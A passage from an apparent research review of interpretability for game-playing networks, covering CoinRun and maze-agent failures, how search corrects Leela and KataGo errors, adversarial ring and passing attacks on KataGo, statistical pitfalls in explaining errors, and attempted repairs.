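Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, had earlier tried to explain individual failures in CoinRun, a video game where the agent avoids enemies and circular saws to reach a coin. Their network received one image at a time, had no memory, and failed on fewer than 1% of levels.

They used attribution, which divides the value network's estimate among the activations of a middle layer. The share for activation a_i is

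a_i × ∫₀¹ (∂V/∂a_i)(t · a) dt

where V is the estimated chance of success and a is the full list of activations. The formula raises all the activations together from zero to their actual values and adds up how much a_i contributes along the way. The shares add up to the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate with every activation at zero. The researchers grouped the channels into features for objects such as coins and saws, then followed each feature's contribution through a level.

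"Understanding RL Vision" describes three CoinRun failures in detail, none caused by misreading an object. In one, an enemy passed in front of a saw while the agent was in the air, and the saw reappeared too late to avoid. In another, the platform the agent was going to land on moved out of view. In the third, the agent pressed down to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. The first two happened because the network has no memory and can't account for things it no longer sees. The agent also picks its actions at random according to the policy's probabilities, and an unlucky pick often contributed to failures.

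The researchers looked for sudden changes in the value estimate and found objects that the network had misidentified. The network once mistook a curved shape in the background for a coin, which raised its estimated chance of success from 95% to 98%. It also mistook the agent's own crouching figure for a saw, which lowered the estimate from 94% to 85%. Each error lasted a single step and didn't change the agent's actions.

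To check their labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights so that later layers couldn't use a chosen feature. If v is the feature's direction, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

which removes the part of the activations that lies along v. They tested each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels the agent failed because of each hazard.

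| Version | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with saws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits caused the failures that the labels predicted and almost no others. Failures involving enemies moving right rose, perhaps because enemies can turn round. But the agent without the saw feature still did much better than the original agent with invisible saws, so the network must have other ways of detecting saws. These induced failures confirm what the features do, but they don't show that a weak saw feature causes the original agent's rare collisions.

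### A wrong goal or a misread maze

An agent can read its surroundings correctly and still go to the wrong place because training gave it the wrong goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. In tests it could be anywhere, and the agent sometimes walked past the turning to the cheese and headed for the top-right corner. This is clearly a mistake, because the best policy always takes a shortest path to the cheese. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a rebuilt version of the maze, credits Hubinger with the idea for such a test in 2019.

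The agent makes this mistake by itself, and fairly predictably. Mini and colleagues found that it reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Three distances, such as how far the cheese is from the point where the routes separate, predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy.

About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels mark where the cheese is. The researchers replaced the activations in these channels with ones from another maze. The agent's preferred move where the routes separate changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, even though there was no cheese there.

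Redirecting the agent in this way induces an error that resembles misreading the maze, because the agent acts as if the cheese were in the wrong place. The agent's natural mistake seems to be different. It sometimes ignored even a strong artificial signal for the cheese's location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, so a missing or weak signal can't easily explain every case. But the agent is also more likely to go for nearby cheese, so it may detect distant cheese less clearly. Comparing the 11 channels in mazes where it reaches the cheese and mazes where it doesn't, with the cheese at the same distance, would help show whether the agent fails to detect the cheese or detects it and ignores it.

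Mini and colleagues also tried to change how much each goal influenced the agent. They calculated a cheese direction by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting this direction made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They calculated a similar direction for the corner. Adding it drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. The researchers could therefore use these directions to make the agent's mistake more common, but not less common. They had found part of how the network pursues the cheese, but not what makes it prefer the corner.

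The preference may be easier to explain from the agent's training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. The agents' preferences were mostly consistent: a single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. Preferences from the first stage often remained after the second, even for features that the second target didn't have.

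Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history, without examining its activations. The model could help explain why an agent has the wrong goal when it perceives its surroundings correctly. But most of their test mazes had no right answer, because training had not determined which of the two objects an agent should prefer.

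## What search corrects and what it misses

If a network ranks a wrong move first, search can still correct the mistake, because the program also evaluates the positions that follow. Whether search finds the right move depends on how often it examines that move and how the value network evaluates the positions that result.

### How search chooses what to examine

Sandmann and colleagues give the rule that Leela's search uses, which follows AlphaZero's. At every position s that a visit passes through, search follows the legal move a with the highest

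score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

- Q(s, a) is the average of the value estimates collected so far after move a, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
- P(s, a) is the policy network's probability for the move.
- N(s, a) is the number of visits the move has had, and Σ_b N(s, b) is the total for all legal moves b.
- c sets the size of the bonus. It grows slowly as visits accumulate.

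The bonus is large for moves to which the policy network assigns a high probability, and it shrinks as a move gets more visits. An unvisited move has no average, so the program gives it a provisional value. In KataGo, this is the value of the current position minus a penalty that grows as search tries more of the high-probability moves.

### A winning move with a 1% probability

Suppose the winning move has a policy probability of 1% and a rival has 60%. To keep the arithmetic short, ignore all other moves, fix c at 2, let the rival's value stay at 0, and give the unvisited winning move a provisional value of −0.2. After N visits, all to the rival, the scores are

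rival: 0 + 2 × 0.60 × √N / (1 + N)

winning move: −0.2 + 2 × 0.01 × √N

After 100 visits, the rival move leads by 0.119 to 0. After 202 visits, the winning move leads by 0.0843 to 0.0840, so it gets visit 203.

If the value network returns +0.9 for the winning move, that move's score jumps to about 1.04, and it gets every subsequent visit as long as later estimates agree. But the program plays the move with the most visits, and the rival move already has 202, so the winning move doesn't overtake it until visit 405. If the search stopped at 300 visits, the program would still play the rival move despite having found the win. KataGo can shorten this delay because, by default, it also compares cautious estimates of each move's value when choosing which move to play.

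If the value network wrongly returns −0.3, the winning move gets its second visit only when the total reaches 1,128 visits, and its third at about 2,370. If every later estimate is also −0.3, the move gets only about 210 of the first 10 million visits. The real number would be several times higher because c grows, but still a tiny share.

Leela gives unlikely moves a better chance of being searched. Before searching, it flattens the policy by raising each probability to the power 1/1.359 and rescaling, which turns a ratio of 60 to 1 into about 20 to 1. When it generates training data, it also treats unvisited moves in the current position as certain wins, so each gets at least one visit. These measures help if only the policy is wrong, but they don't correct a bad value estimate.

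### When the values are wrong along the whole line

Suppose KataGo is about to lose a ring of stones, but its value network gives it a 99% chance of winning until just before the capture. Averaging more of these estimates still gives 99%. Search can correct the error only by reaching positions close enough to the capture for the network to evaluate them correctly.

Search can need an enormous number of visits to reach a capture at the end of a long line. When all the moves seem equally good, search divides its visits roughly according to their policy probabilities. If each move leading to the capture has a probability of 50%, half the visits follow the first move, a quarter follow the first two, and about one in a million follows a 20-move line to the end. Search then has to double its total visits to reach one move deeper with the same number of visits.

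Even when search reaches the capture, it averages the correct result with the earlier wrong estimates. Adding ten estimates of −1 to 1,000 estimates of +0.98 lowers the average only to +0.96. The average falls faster once search starts selecting the opponent's best replies, but this change has to happen at each turn along the line.

### Forgotten puzzles recover quickly

Forgotten chess puzzles are close to the case where only the policy is wrong. The solution's starting probability is usually well above 1% (the median is 15.9%), and the value network usually evaluates the position as winning once the move has been played.

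Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's engine on these puzzles with different search budgets. They also built a version that kept the original value network but took its policy from the penultimate layer, before the final layer demotes many of the solutions. The table shows how often each version played the right first move.

| Positions searched | Forgotten, normal policy | Forgotten, penultimate layer | Solved, normal policy | Solved, penultimate layer |
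|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 100.0% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | >99.99% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | >99.99% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.99% |

Forgotten puzzles take more search to solve with the final layer than with the penultimate layer. The two versions share a value network, so the difference must come from the policy. When search is limited to 8 positions, switching to the penultimate layer gains about 1,870 forgotten puzzles and loses about 330 solved ones. The penultimate layer's policy is still much weaker in ordinary games.

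The normal engine failed to solve 71 of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles at any budget, and the modified engine failed to solve 38. Value errors may explain some of these failures, as they do for most of the 49 puzzles where the training search missed the solution.

### Attacks on KataGo that fade with search

A small amount of search defeats the attack that tricks KataGo into passing too early. Wang and colleagues found that the adversary won 88% of games when KataGo had 8 visits per move, 8% when it had 16, and none when it had 32 or more. Just before the losing pass, KataGo's value network wrongly estimates its chance of winning at above 99.5%. But if both players pass, the game ends and the program scores it exactly from the rules. That score is only two moves away, so a short search can find it despite the bad estimate.

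The gift attack, which works because KataGo's network doesn't account for a repetition rule, takes more search to overcome. Tseng and colleagues measured its 91% win rate at 512 visits, although KataGo needs only about 64 to play better than any person. With more search, the win rate fell much faster than it did for the strongest ring attacks, probably because search itself applies the repetition rule. A few moves after the gift, search reaches positions where KataGo can't recapture and the adversary's group gets its second eye. The network can evaluate these positions without accounting for repetition.

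### Ring attacks that survive it

The original ring attack held up much better against deeper search. Against KataGo's strongest network of June 2022, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move, 82% of 50 games at 1 million and 72% of 50 games at 10 million. The drop from 82% to 72% could be chance with so few games, but the drop from 97.3% is too large to be chance. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues ran that search on 1,024 parallel threads, which makes it somewhat weaker than the same number of visits on one thread.

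Tseng and colleagues later trained adversaries against newer networks. The last three rows are for a network they had trained against a series of ring attacks.

| Ring adversary | Network it attacked | Wins at a lower budget | Wins at a higher budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Continuous" | KataGo, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 |
| "Big" | KataGo, May 2024 | 75% at 4,096 visits | 56% at 65,536 |
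| Last of the series | Specially trained, January 2024 | 59% at 4,096 visits | 42% at 65,536 |
| "Stall" | Specially trained, January 2024 | 91% at 512 visits | 5% at 4,096 |
| "Atari" | Specially trained, January 2024 | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 |

Tseng and colleagues didn't test the larger networks that KataGo's developers had already begun releasing in May 2024, so the table can't show how well current versions resist such attacks.

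The last three adversaries all exploit the same network's misjudgment of rings, but at 4,096 visits two of them nearly stop working while the third still wins most of its games. Search can therefore sometimes correct the misjudgment. In the "atari" adversary's games, KataGo makes its final mistake one move before the capture, so it may not need to search far ahead to find the danger. The adversary that keeps winning may make the loss unavoidable much earlier.

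Win rates also depend on how well the adversary predicts its opponent's moves. The passing adversary normally simulates KataGo without search. It won 15% of games this way against KataGo with 8 visits, but 88% when it simulated KataGo's search accurately. An attack's win rate can therefore fall because the adversary no longer reaches the position it needs, even if KataGo would still misjudge that position.

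Nearly any attack should weaken somewhat as KataGo searches more, because KataGo plays better. To allow for this, Tseng and colleagues compared each attack with games between KataGo and a copy of itself with a fixed search budget. KataGo needed a larger increase in search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat the copy. Search helps against these attacks, but it is an unusually inefficient defence.

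### KataGo against perfect play

Exactly solved positions let researchers test a network without an adversary, but few are available. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) solves complete boards of up to 30 points, whereas a standard board has 361. The result under perfect play can also depend on the repetition rule. On a 4-by-7 board, Black wins by 28 points under a simpler rule but by only 12 under positional superko.

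Endgames are easier to solve because secure stones divide the board into small, separate fights. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) used a solver that works out each fight and then combines the results. They started with 22 puzzles that White can win by half a point, taken from a book on the mathematics of Go, and with versions from Müller's earlier work that have clearer boundaries between the fights. They added simplified versions of one puzzle and positions from perfectly played games. The table gives the share of positions where KataGo chose a winning move, averaged over five runs.

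| Positions | Number | Weak network, no search | Weak network, 100 visits | Strong network, no search | Strong network, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Clearer versions | 22 | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| From perfect games | 126 | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one puzzle | 371 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

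Many positions in the last two sets have between four and ten winning moves, which partly explains the high scores.

Husna and Müller then raised the budget in steps to 102,400 visits. The weak network kept improving on the harder puzzles, though it reached only about 60%. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. Each puzzle in a set of 22 is worth 4.5 percentage points, so the decline may involve only a few positions, but two of their examples show how it can happen.

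In one puzzle, the only winning move is at K1. The move's value rises during the search and then falls, and after 25,600 visits almost all further visits go to a losing move at F11. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at below 40% after every move, including K1. In the other puzzle, KataGo chooses a winning move at P9 after about 1,600 visits, but with more search it switches to a losing move at C5. It rates the losing moves in this puzzle highly too.

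KataGo's value network doesn't distinguish the winning moves from the losing ones in either puzzle. The rule therefore allocates visits based on small differences between unreliable estimates, and more visits can make the wrong move look better supported. Some of these puzzles take more than 60 moves to play out, so search seldom reaches a final score that would show which move wins. Husna and Müller found that KataGo has particular trouble with long corridors of similar value and often chooses a simple capture worth slightly less.

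These mistakes matter against a perfect opponent. Using 500 visits per move against the solver, KataGo kept its win in 90.8% of games that started from the perfect-game positions. In chess, Husna and Müller cite work by Haque and colleagues in which more search usually helped Leela in solved endgames, but a short search sometimes replaced the network's correct move with a wrong one.

### What recovery says about the cause

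If a little search corrects a mistake, a correct evaluation is only a few moves away. That evaluation may come from the value network, as in most forgotten puzzles, or from the rules, as when KataGo passes too early. The correction alone therefore doesn't show that the value network was right about the original position.

Recovering a move through search also doesn't show what happened inside the policy network. Search could just as easily recover a move that ranked first in the middle layers but not in the last layer as one that ranked first in no layer. Only the logit lens and the look-ahead experiments distinguish these cases.

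A mistake that survives a large search is strong evidence that the value estimates are wrong along much of the line, especially if the search has examined the right move many times. This fits Wu's explanation that KataGo counts the same liberties or eyes twice around a ring, because that error would remain in every position until the ring breaks or the capture is close. Any other lasting misjudgement of the ring would fit equally well. The endgame mistakes, which don't involve rings, also survive search.

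Researchers can learn more from search by applying it to a fixed position instead of whole games. They can play out the line that refutes KataGo's move and run the value network alone on each position along it. The first position the network evaluates correctly shows how deep the search has to go. Researchers can also compare the network's activations on that position with those on the misjudged position just before it.

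## Testing whether a diagnosis is a cause or only a plausible story

When Lin and colleagues removed a white pawn from g2, Leela's network played the checkmate it had missed, and they could give a convincing account of why. An account like that may still be wrong. To show that a diagnosis identifies the cause of an error, researchers need to do four things:

1. use it to predict errors in positions that played no part in finding it
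2. show that the effect is larger than comparable changes would produce
3. show that rival explanations fit the evidence less well
4. name similar positions where the error shouldn't occur, and check them

A diagnosis that rules nothing out cannot be refuted. If a chess network misses a sacrifice, researchers can say it is too cautious. If it plays a similar sacrifice in the next position, they can say it was less cautious there. The explanation fits both results, so neither supports it.

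An explanation for a single position is especially easy to construct. About 57,600 sparse features were active in the position that Lin and colleagues studied, and their method keeps the 200 with the largest effects on a move. It would keep 200 in any position, whether or not the network had made a mistake, and a few of them would probably fit some account of what went wrong. The effects Lin and colleagues measured were real, but they still had to choose which features to build an explanation from. A reader who sees only the chosen features can't tell how many other explanations the rest would have supported.

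*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Parts of its brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the standard analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Researchers who test 57,600 features separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, should expect about 2,880 false alarms.

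### Early warnings from Atari and Hex

Researchers studying video games met this problem early. They often used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about game-playing agents that relied on these maps, only three of which came with any further experimental evidence.

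One popular claim was that good agents in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, seem to aim for tunnels through the wall. These agents do open tunnels, and the maps highlight them. Atrey and colleagues tested the claim by moving the tunnel sideways and, separately, by mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general, the highlighting should have followed the tunnel. Instead it faded as the tunnel moved left and grew stronger as it moved right. This made the map poor evidence for the general claim, though the agent may still aim at tunnels on one side, since the experiment measured the highlighting and not where the ball went.

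Atrey and colleagues found a different problem in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player's own character. When they altered the score, the agent played worse, and how much worse depended on the alteration. The highlighting hardly varied, so it couldn't show which alterations affected the agent's play.

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), Lovering, Forde and colleagues combined probes with tests of play to study an AlphaZero-style agent for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A bridge is a pair of pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other to connect the pieces. The researchers built boards where the opponent breaks into a bridge and the agent wins only if it gives the right reply. By the end of training,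 the agent could use bridges and all the other connecting patterns they tested.

The agent was worse at avoiding dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them. It still wasted moves on them in 25% of the tests, and the probes were also less accurate for dead cells than for connecting patterns. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether failing to recognise a pattern on a particular board leads to a mistake on that board, so these results don't establish the obvious explanation that the agent wastes moves because it doesn't recognise dead cells. They also point out that the agent has little reason to avoid a wasted move that doesn't change the result. It could therefore represent dead cells poorly because they rarely matter to winning.

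Another reason for caution is that the agent's play in these tests began to improve before the probes did, apparently because search found the patterns first and the network learned them afterwards. The patterns that probes detect in the network therefore can't explain the agent's first successes.

### Facts that a probe can read

A probe can accurately decode a fact that the network never uses. Balogh and Jelasity found that chess models make illegal moves even when a probe can decode the board, and they used gradients to test whether the models use what the probe reads. At the last layer, they calculated which change to the activations would most affect the probe's error and which would most affect the error in the predicted move. The two directions were almost at right angles in every model, with average cosine distances between 0.966 and 1.000, where 1 is a right angle. A small change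 to what the probe reads would therefore barely affect the move. This result covers only the last layer, and editing the internal representation of the board at middle layers does change the moves of similar models.

A probe can also succeed partly because the information was already easy to read from the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test on BERT, a language model, with entirely random weights. A simple probe could still partly distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones, because the words of a review carry information about its tone and a random network scrambles the words without destroying that information. Comparing a trained network with randomised copies removed some false findings and made other effects much smaller.

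Lovering and colleagues used a control designed for board games, in which they rearranged the cells of every Hex board in the same way. This kept all the information but destroyed the connections that matter in Hex. They subtracted the accuracy of probes on the scrambled boards from their accuracy on real ones. For two patterns near the edge, the probes were accurate but the difference was small. They suggest that these patterns have so few possible arrangements that a probe can learn them without help from the network.

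Sparse features need a similar check. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which researchers found apparently meaningful features in transformers with random weights. Chess players rated Leela's sparse features as more consistent than its individual neurons, but that comparison doesn't show how much of the consistency comes from training. Having the same players rate features from an untrained copy would help measure this.

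### Controls that rule out too little

Researchers commonly test a diagnosis by comparing the effect of changing the chosen component with that of changing random ones. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how a misleading result can pass this test. A small language model chose which of two cities was a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons also mattered for reworded questions and new countries, so they might seem to hold the model's knowledge of capitals.

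Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, and the answer hardly changed. Their values were nearly the same for every country, typically varying by 0.12 around a size of 2.53. Zeroing the neurons had removed a constant the model relies on, and there was no evidence that they held information about any particular capital.

A suspected safety feature in Leela could mislead researchers in the same way. If zeroing it makes the network play a forgotten sacrifice, researchers should also set the feature to the value it has in similar positions where the network plays the sacrifice correctly. If this has no effect, the feature doesn't explain why the network fails in one position and succeeds in the other.

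Running more random controls doesn't solve this problem. If a chosen change has a larger effect than B random ones, the probability of this happening by luck is at most

1 / (B + 1)

when the chosen change is no different from the others. Twenty random changes are enough to bring this below 5%, and the 50 random directions that Sandmann and colleagues used bring it to about 2%. These controls count against luck and the sheer size of the push as explanations, but not against a general push towards captures and checks.

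### Changes that the network never normally meets

An experiment can also produce an effect that has no role in the network's ordinary play. Some saliency methods blur part of an image, which gives the agent a picture the game could never produce. Atrey and colleagues avoided this by changing the game's state and using the game to render the new image. Minimal pairs in chess and Go have the same advantage.

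Activation patching is less artificial than zeroing because it uses values that the network has computed. But it combines parts of two runs, and the combination may never occur naturally. Steering is more artificial than patching, and a push as large as the one that worked best on Leela may act through a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute among language-model researchers over interventions that may activate such dormant pathways. Critics said the resulting explanations misrepresent how the model works. Researchers who used the method replied that it still let them predict and control the model's behaviour. That reply is reasonable if the aim is to change a network's moves, but much weaker if the aim is to explain a blunder, because a pathway that was dormant during the blunder can't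 have caused it.

### Backups and duplicate causes

Ablation can miss a component's role when other components do the same thing, as with the three bishop features in the missed checkmate. A successful experiment can also mislead researchers, because a different group of components might have worked just as well. Yavuz studied two-step questions, such as naming the enemy (Scar) of the main character (Simba) in *The Lion King*. Copying 12 neurons' activations from a question about the main character usually made the models switch to the intermediate answer, "Simba".

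Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In one model, four neurons were enough to make it prefer "Simba". Across three models, all 12 together changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those, either of two subsets that shared no neurons could also change it, so calling either subset the cause would be misleading. Using activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the right answer's lead, so part of the effect came from disrupting "Scar" rather than supplying "Simba".

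Testing every subset is practical only for small groups of features. The 200 features in one of Lin and colleagues' pathways have about 10⁶⁰ subsets. Researchers could instead test every combination of a few features central to their explanation, such as the pawn, queen-exchange and rook-check features in the missed checkmate.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

Even a complete search can leave the cause undecided. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to compute it:

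(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could test every part of it. They found 85 parts that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. Each part had about 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. The researchers also started from two possible algorithms and searched the network for places that might implement them. Both algorithms fit perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

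The problem got worse in larger networks. Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A Go or chess network has to do far more than compute XOR, so fewer explanations may fit its behaviour, but it also has vastly more parts in which to find them.

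Studies of language models disagree about whether different circuits found for the same behavior are interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that circuits made of different components can be functionally interchangeable in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that different reasonable choices of analysis produce circuits that aren't interchangeable. Choosing between interchangeable circuits may not affect what researchers predict, but if the circuits aren't interchangeable, two careful teams could study the same blunder and recommend different repairs.

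One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it helps people predict or control a network, a view Méloux and colleagues take seriously. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is also sympathetic, but argues that a test of usefulness still needs a baseline. It also points out, in answer to people who expect better methods to solve the problem, that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical controls. It doesn't apply these demands to exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, so tracing a single missed checkmate is defensible as long as researchers treat the result as a hypothesis.

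To test rival explanations of a particular blunder, researchers need to find positions where those explanations predict different moves or evaluations. For KataGo's rings, a living ring that it wrongly judged to be dead would be such a position. This testing doesn't require the one true description of the whole network.

### A successful prediction about passing

Haoxing Du made the best prediction of this kind while studying Leela Zero, though it concerns a small flaw rather than a famous blunder. The policy network has 362 outputs, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. Passing has no point on the board, and Du wanted to know where the network stores information about it.

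The end of the policy network is simple enough to read directly. It combines the last layer's 256 channels into two board-sized grids, then computes every move's score from them. Both grids resemble a map of the good moves. In one, the network has shifted the map down by a row, which leaves the top row free. If f is the shifted grid and g the unshifted one, the score for passing is

pass = Σ_i u_i f_i + Σ_i w_i g_i + b

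where i runs over the points, and u, w and b are learned. The largest weights in u are in the free top row, so the network mainly uses that row to decide whether to pass. The weights in w are smaller and uneven, and the third row from the bottom has more influence than the rest of that grid.

This looks like a leak, because high activations in that row normally mean that the network is likely to play there, which is no reason to pass. Du therefore predicted that the network would be more likely to pass when its best moves were in the third row from the bottom.

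To test this, Du made an artificial position with strong moves in that row, and three others that differed from it only in orientation. The network's preferences among ordinary moves looked essentially the same on all four boards, but its probability of passing was about two to three times as high on the first board as on the others. The boards are equivalent under the rules of Go, so the correct probability is the same for all four, and the network was wrong about at least one.

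The prediction came from the weights and specified both where the flaw should appear and where it shouldn't. The other orientations were a good control because changing a board's orientation doesn't change how good passing is. Someone could have found the difference by rotating many boards, but would not have known beforehand which orientation would show the flaw or why.

The evidence is still limited, because a convolutional network can treat rotated boards differently for other reasons, and a random guess would pick the board with the highest pass probability one time in four. The size of the difference makes luck less likely, but testing many positions would give better evidence. Researchers could also set the weights for that row to zero and check whether the difference disappears. Du had an easier task than someone explaining a lost ring, because only two simple steps separate the last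 channels from the decision to pass.

### How the main diagnoses compare

The table shows how diagnoses of six kinds of error fare on the four tests. The grades apply to the proposed causes, since the errors themselves are well established. For rings, Wu's edited positions show that a closed ring triggers the misjudgement, but nobody has observed the proposed double counting. Wang and colleagues claim only that the channels they found are linked to the weakness. For forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues found the same pattern in several Leela networks but ran their causal experiments on only one.

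The Sokoban diagnosis has the strongest evidence of being a cause, partly because the researchers designed levels around the suspected weakness and could supply the missing step of the plan. It applies only to failures caused by too little time to plan.

| Error and proposed cause | Predicts new errors | Survives controls | Beats rival explanations | Predicts where the error is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
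| Lost rings: counting liberties or eyes twice | Yes, in other Go programs | Only for the ring as trigger | No | Yes, in broken rings |
| Forgotten puzzles: a preference for safety | Partly; steering works on new puzzles | Yes, against random directions | Partly | No |
| Missed checkmate: defensive fixation | Untested | Too few controls | No | Only in one position |
| Two-stone gift: ignoring the repetition rule | Partly, in older networks | Yes, with the board unchanged | Yes, for the missed danger | Yes, if recapture is legal |
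| Illegal Othello moves: gaps in local rules | Untested | Only for the rules | No | No |
| Blocked Sokoban corridors: an unfinished plan | Yes, in longer corridors | Yes, against random edits | Mostly | Yes, with time to think |

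## Repairs, and whether the diagnoses helped

A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a repair, and developers can often repair a network without knowing the cause of its mistakes. A principled repair should meet four conditions:

1. It follows from the diagnosed cause, so a different diagnosis would have led to a different repair.
2. It corrects mistakes of the same kind in positions that played no part in designing it.
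3. It costs little ordinary playing strength.
4. It survives a fresh attack, in which someone trains a new adversary against the repaired program.

A repair that doesn't follow from a diagnosis may still work well, but it isn't evidence that the diagnosis helped.

Tseng and colleagues use a related standard for a robust Go program. The program shouldn't lose through blunders a person would avoid, an adversary should need a lot of computation to beat it, and extra search should overcome its weaknesses efficiently.

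### Hand-written rules and inputs

The simplest repairs don't change the network. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a rule that Wang and colleagues added to stop KataGo from passing too early, which forbids it to pass while it has a legal move outside its own territory. The next adversary they trained won by capturing rings of stones instead, so the rule seems to have blocked the original attack. Its main drawback is that games usually continue until the whole board is settled. The value network's estimate is still wrong, but it can no longer make KataGo lose by passing too early.

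This rule was easy to write because the bad move was easy to describe. An equivalent rule for rings would depend on whether a ring is in danger, and determining that can require reading a complicated fight.

Developers can also calculate a fact outside the network and supply it as an input, as KataGo's developers do with liberty counts and ladders. These inputs follow from a diagnosis, since Wu had identified both as hard for convolutional networks. But he based that diagnosis on the networks' play and his knowledge of how convolutions work, without tracing the mistakes through the activations.

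An input helps only with the fact it contains. KataGo still misjudged a ladder that depended on a deep tactic, and its superko input marks only moves that are illegal this turn, so it doesn't show the danger of the two-stone gift. That diagnosis suggests one repair, an input that marks captures the opponent couldn't answer by recapturing. Wu instead added positions from the gift attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues' main results for the May 2024 network cover only ring attacks, so they don't show whether the added training worked.

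Chess developers design inputs too. Stockfish 18 introduced a network with inputs for threats between pieces. Stockfish 19 removed redundant threat inputs, added inputs for pairs of pawns and retired a second, smaller network that had played worse in some positions. These changes made the engine stronger, but the developers didn't design them to fix a traced cause of particular blunders.

### Training KataGo on rings

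In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from hand-written positions based on the ring attack. Go players online kept finding other arrangements that KataGo misjudged, so he added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. The rest of the games were ordinary self-play, which helps preserve KataGo's general strength.

The original adversary won all of its test games against KataGo's June 2022 network. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack researchers' website, reports that it won only 5.9% of 2,000 games against a May 2023 network. Both networks played without search.

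The researchers then trained the adversary for another 168 million steps against the new network. The adversary won 47% of 400 games when KataGo had 4,096 visits per move, and seven of 40 when KataGo had 100,000. It still attacked rings, but it now built them near the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every point, so a change of location should be one of the easier variations for the network to handle, although the surrounding stones and edges also change.

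The table shows how the strongest ring adversary tested against each network performed.

| KataGo network | Time training on rings | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97.3% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | About 5 months | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | About 12 months | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | About 17 months | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

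The adversary's win rate rises from May 2023 onwards, even though KataGo had trained on more rings, so the repair did not stop new adversaries from winning. The May 2024 network had even trained on positions from the adversary that beat its predecessor, and the next adversary still won with a larger, more oblong ring. The rising win rate doesn't mean that the extra training made KataGo worse, because the two later adversaries started from the May 2023 one and so had more training too.

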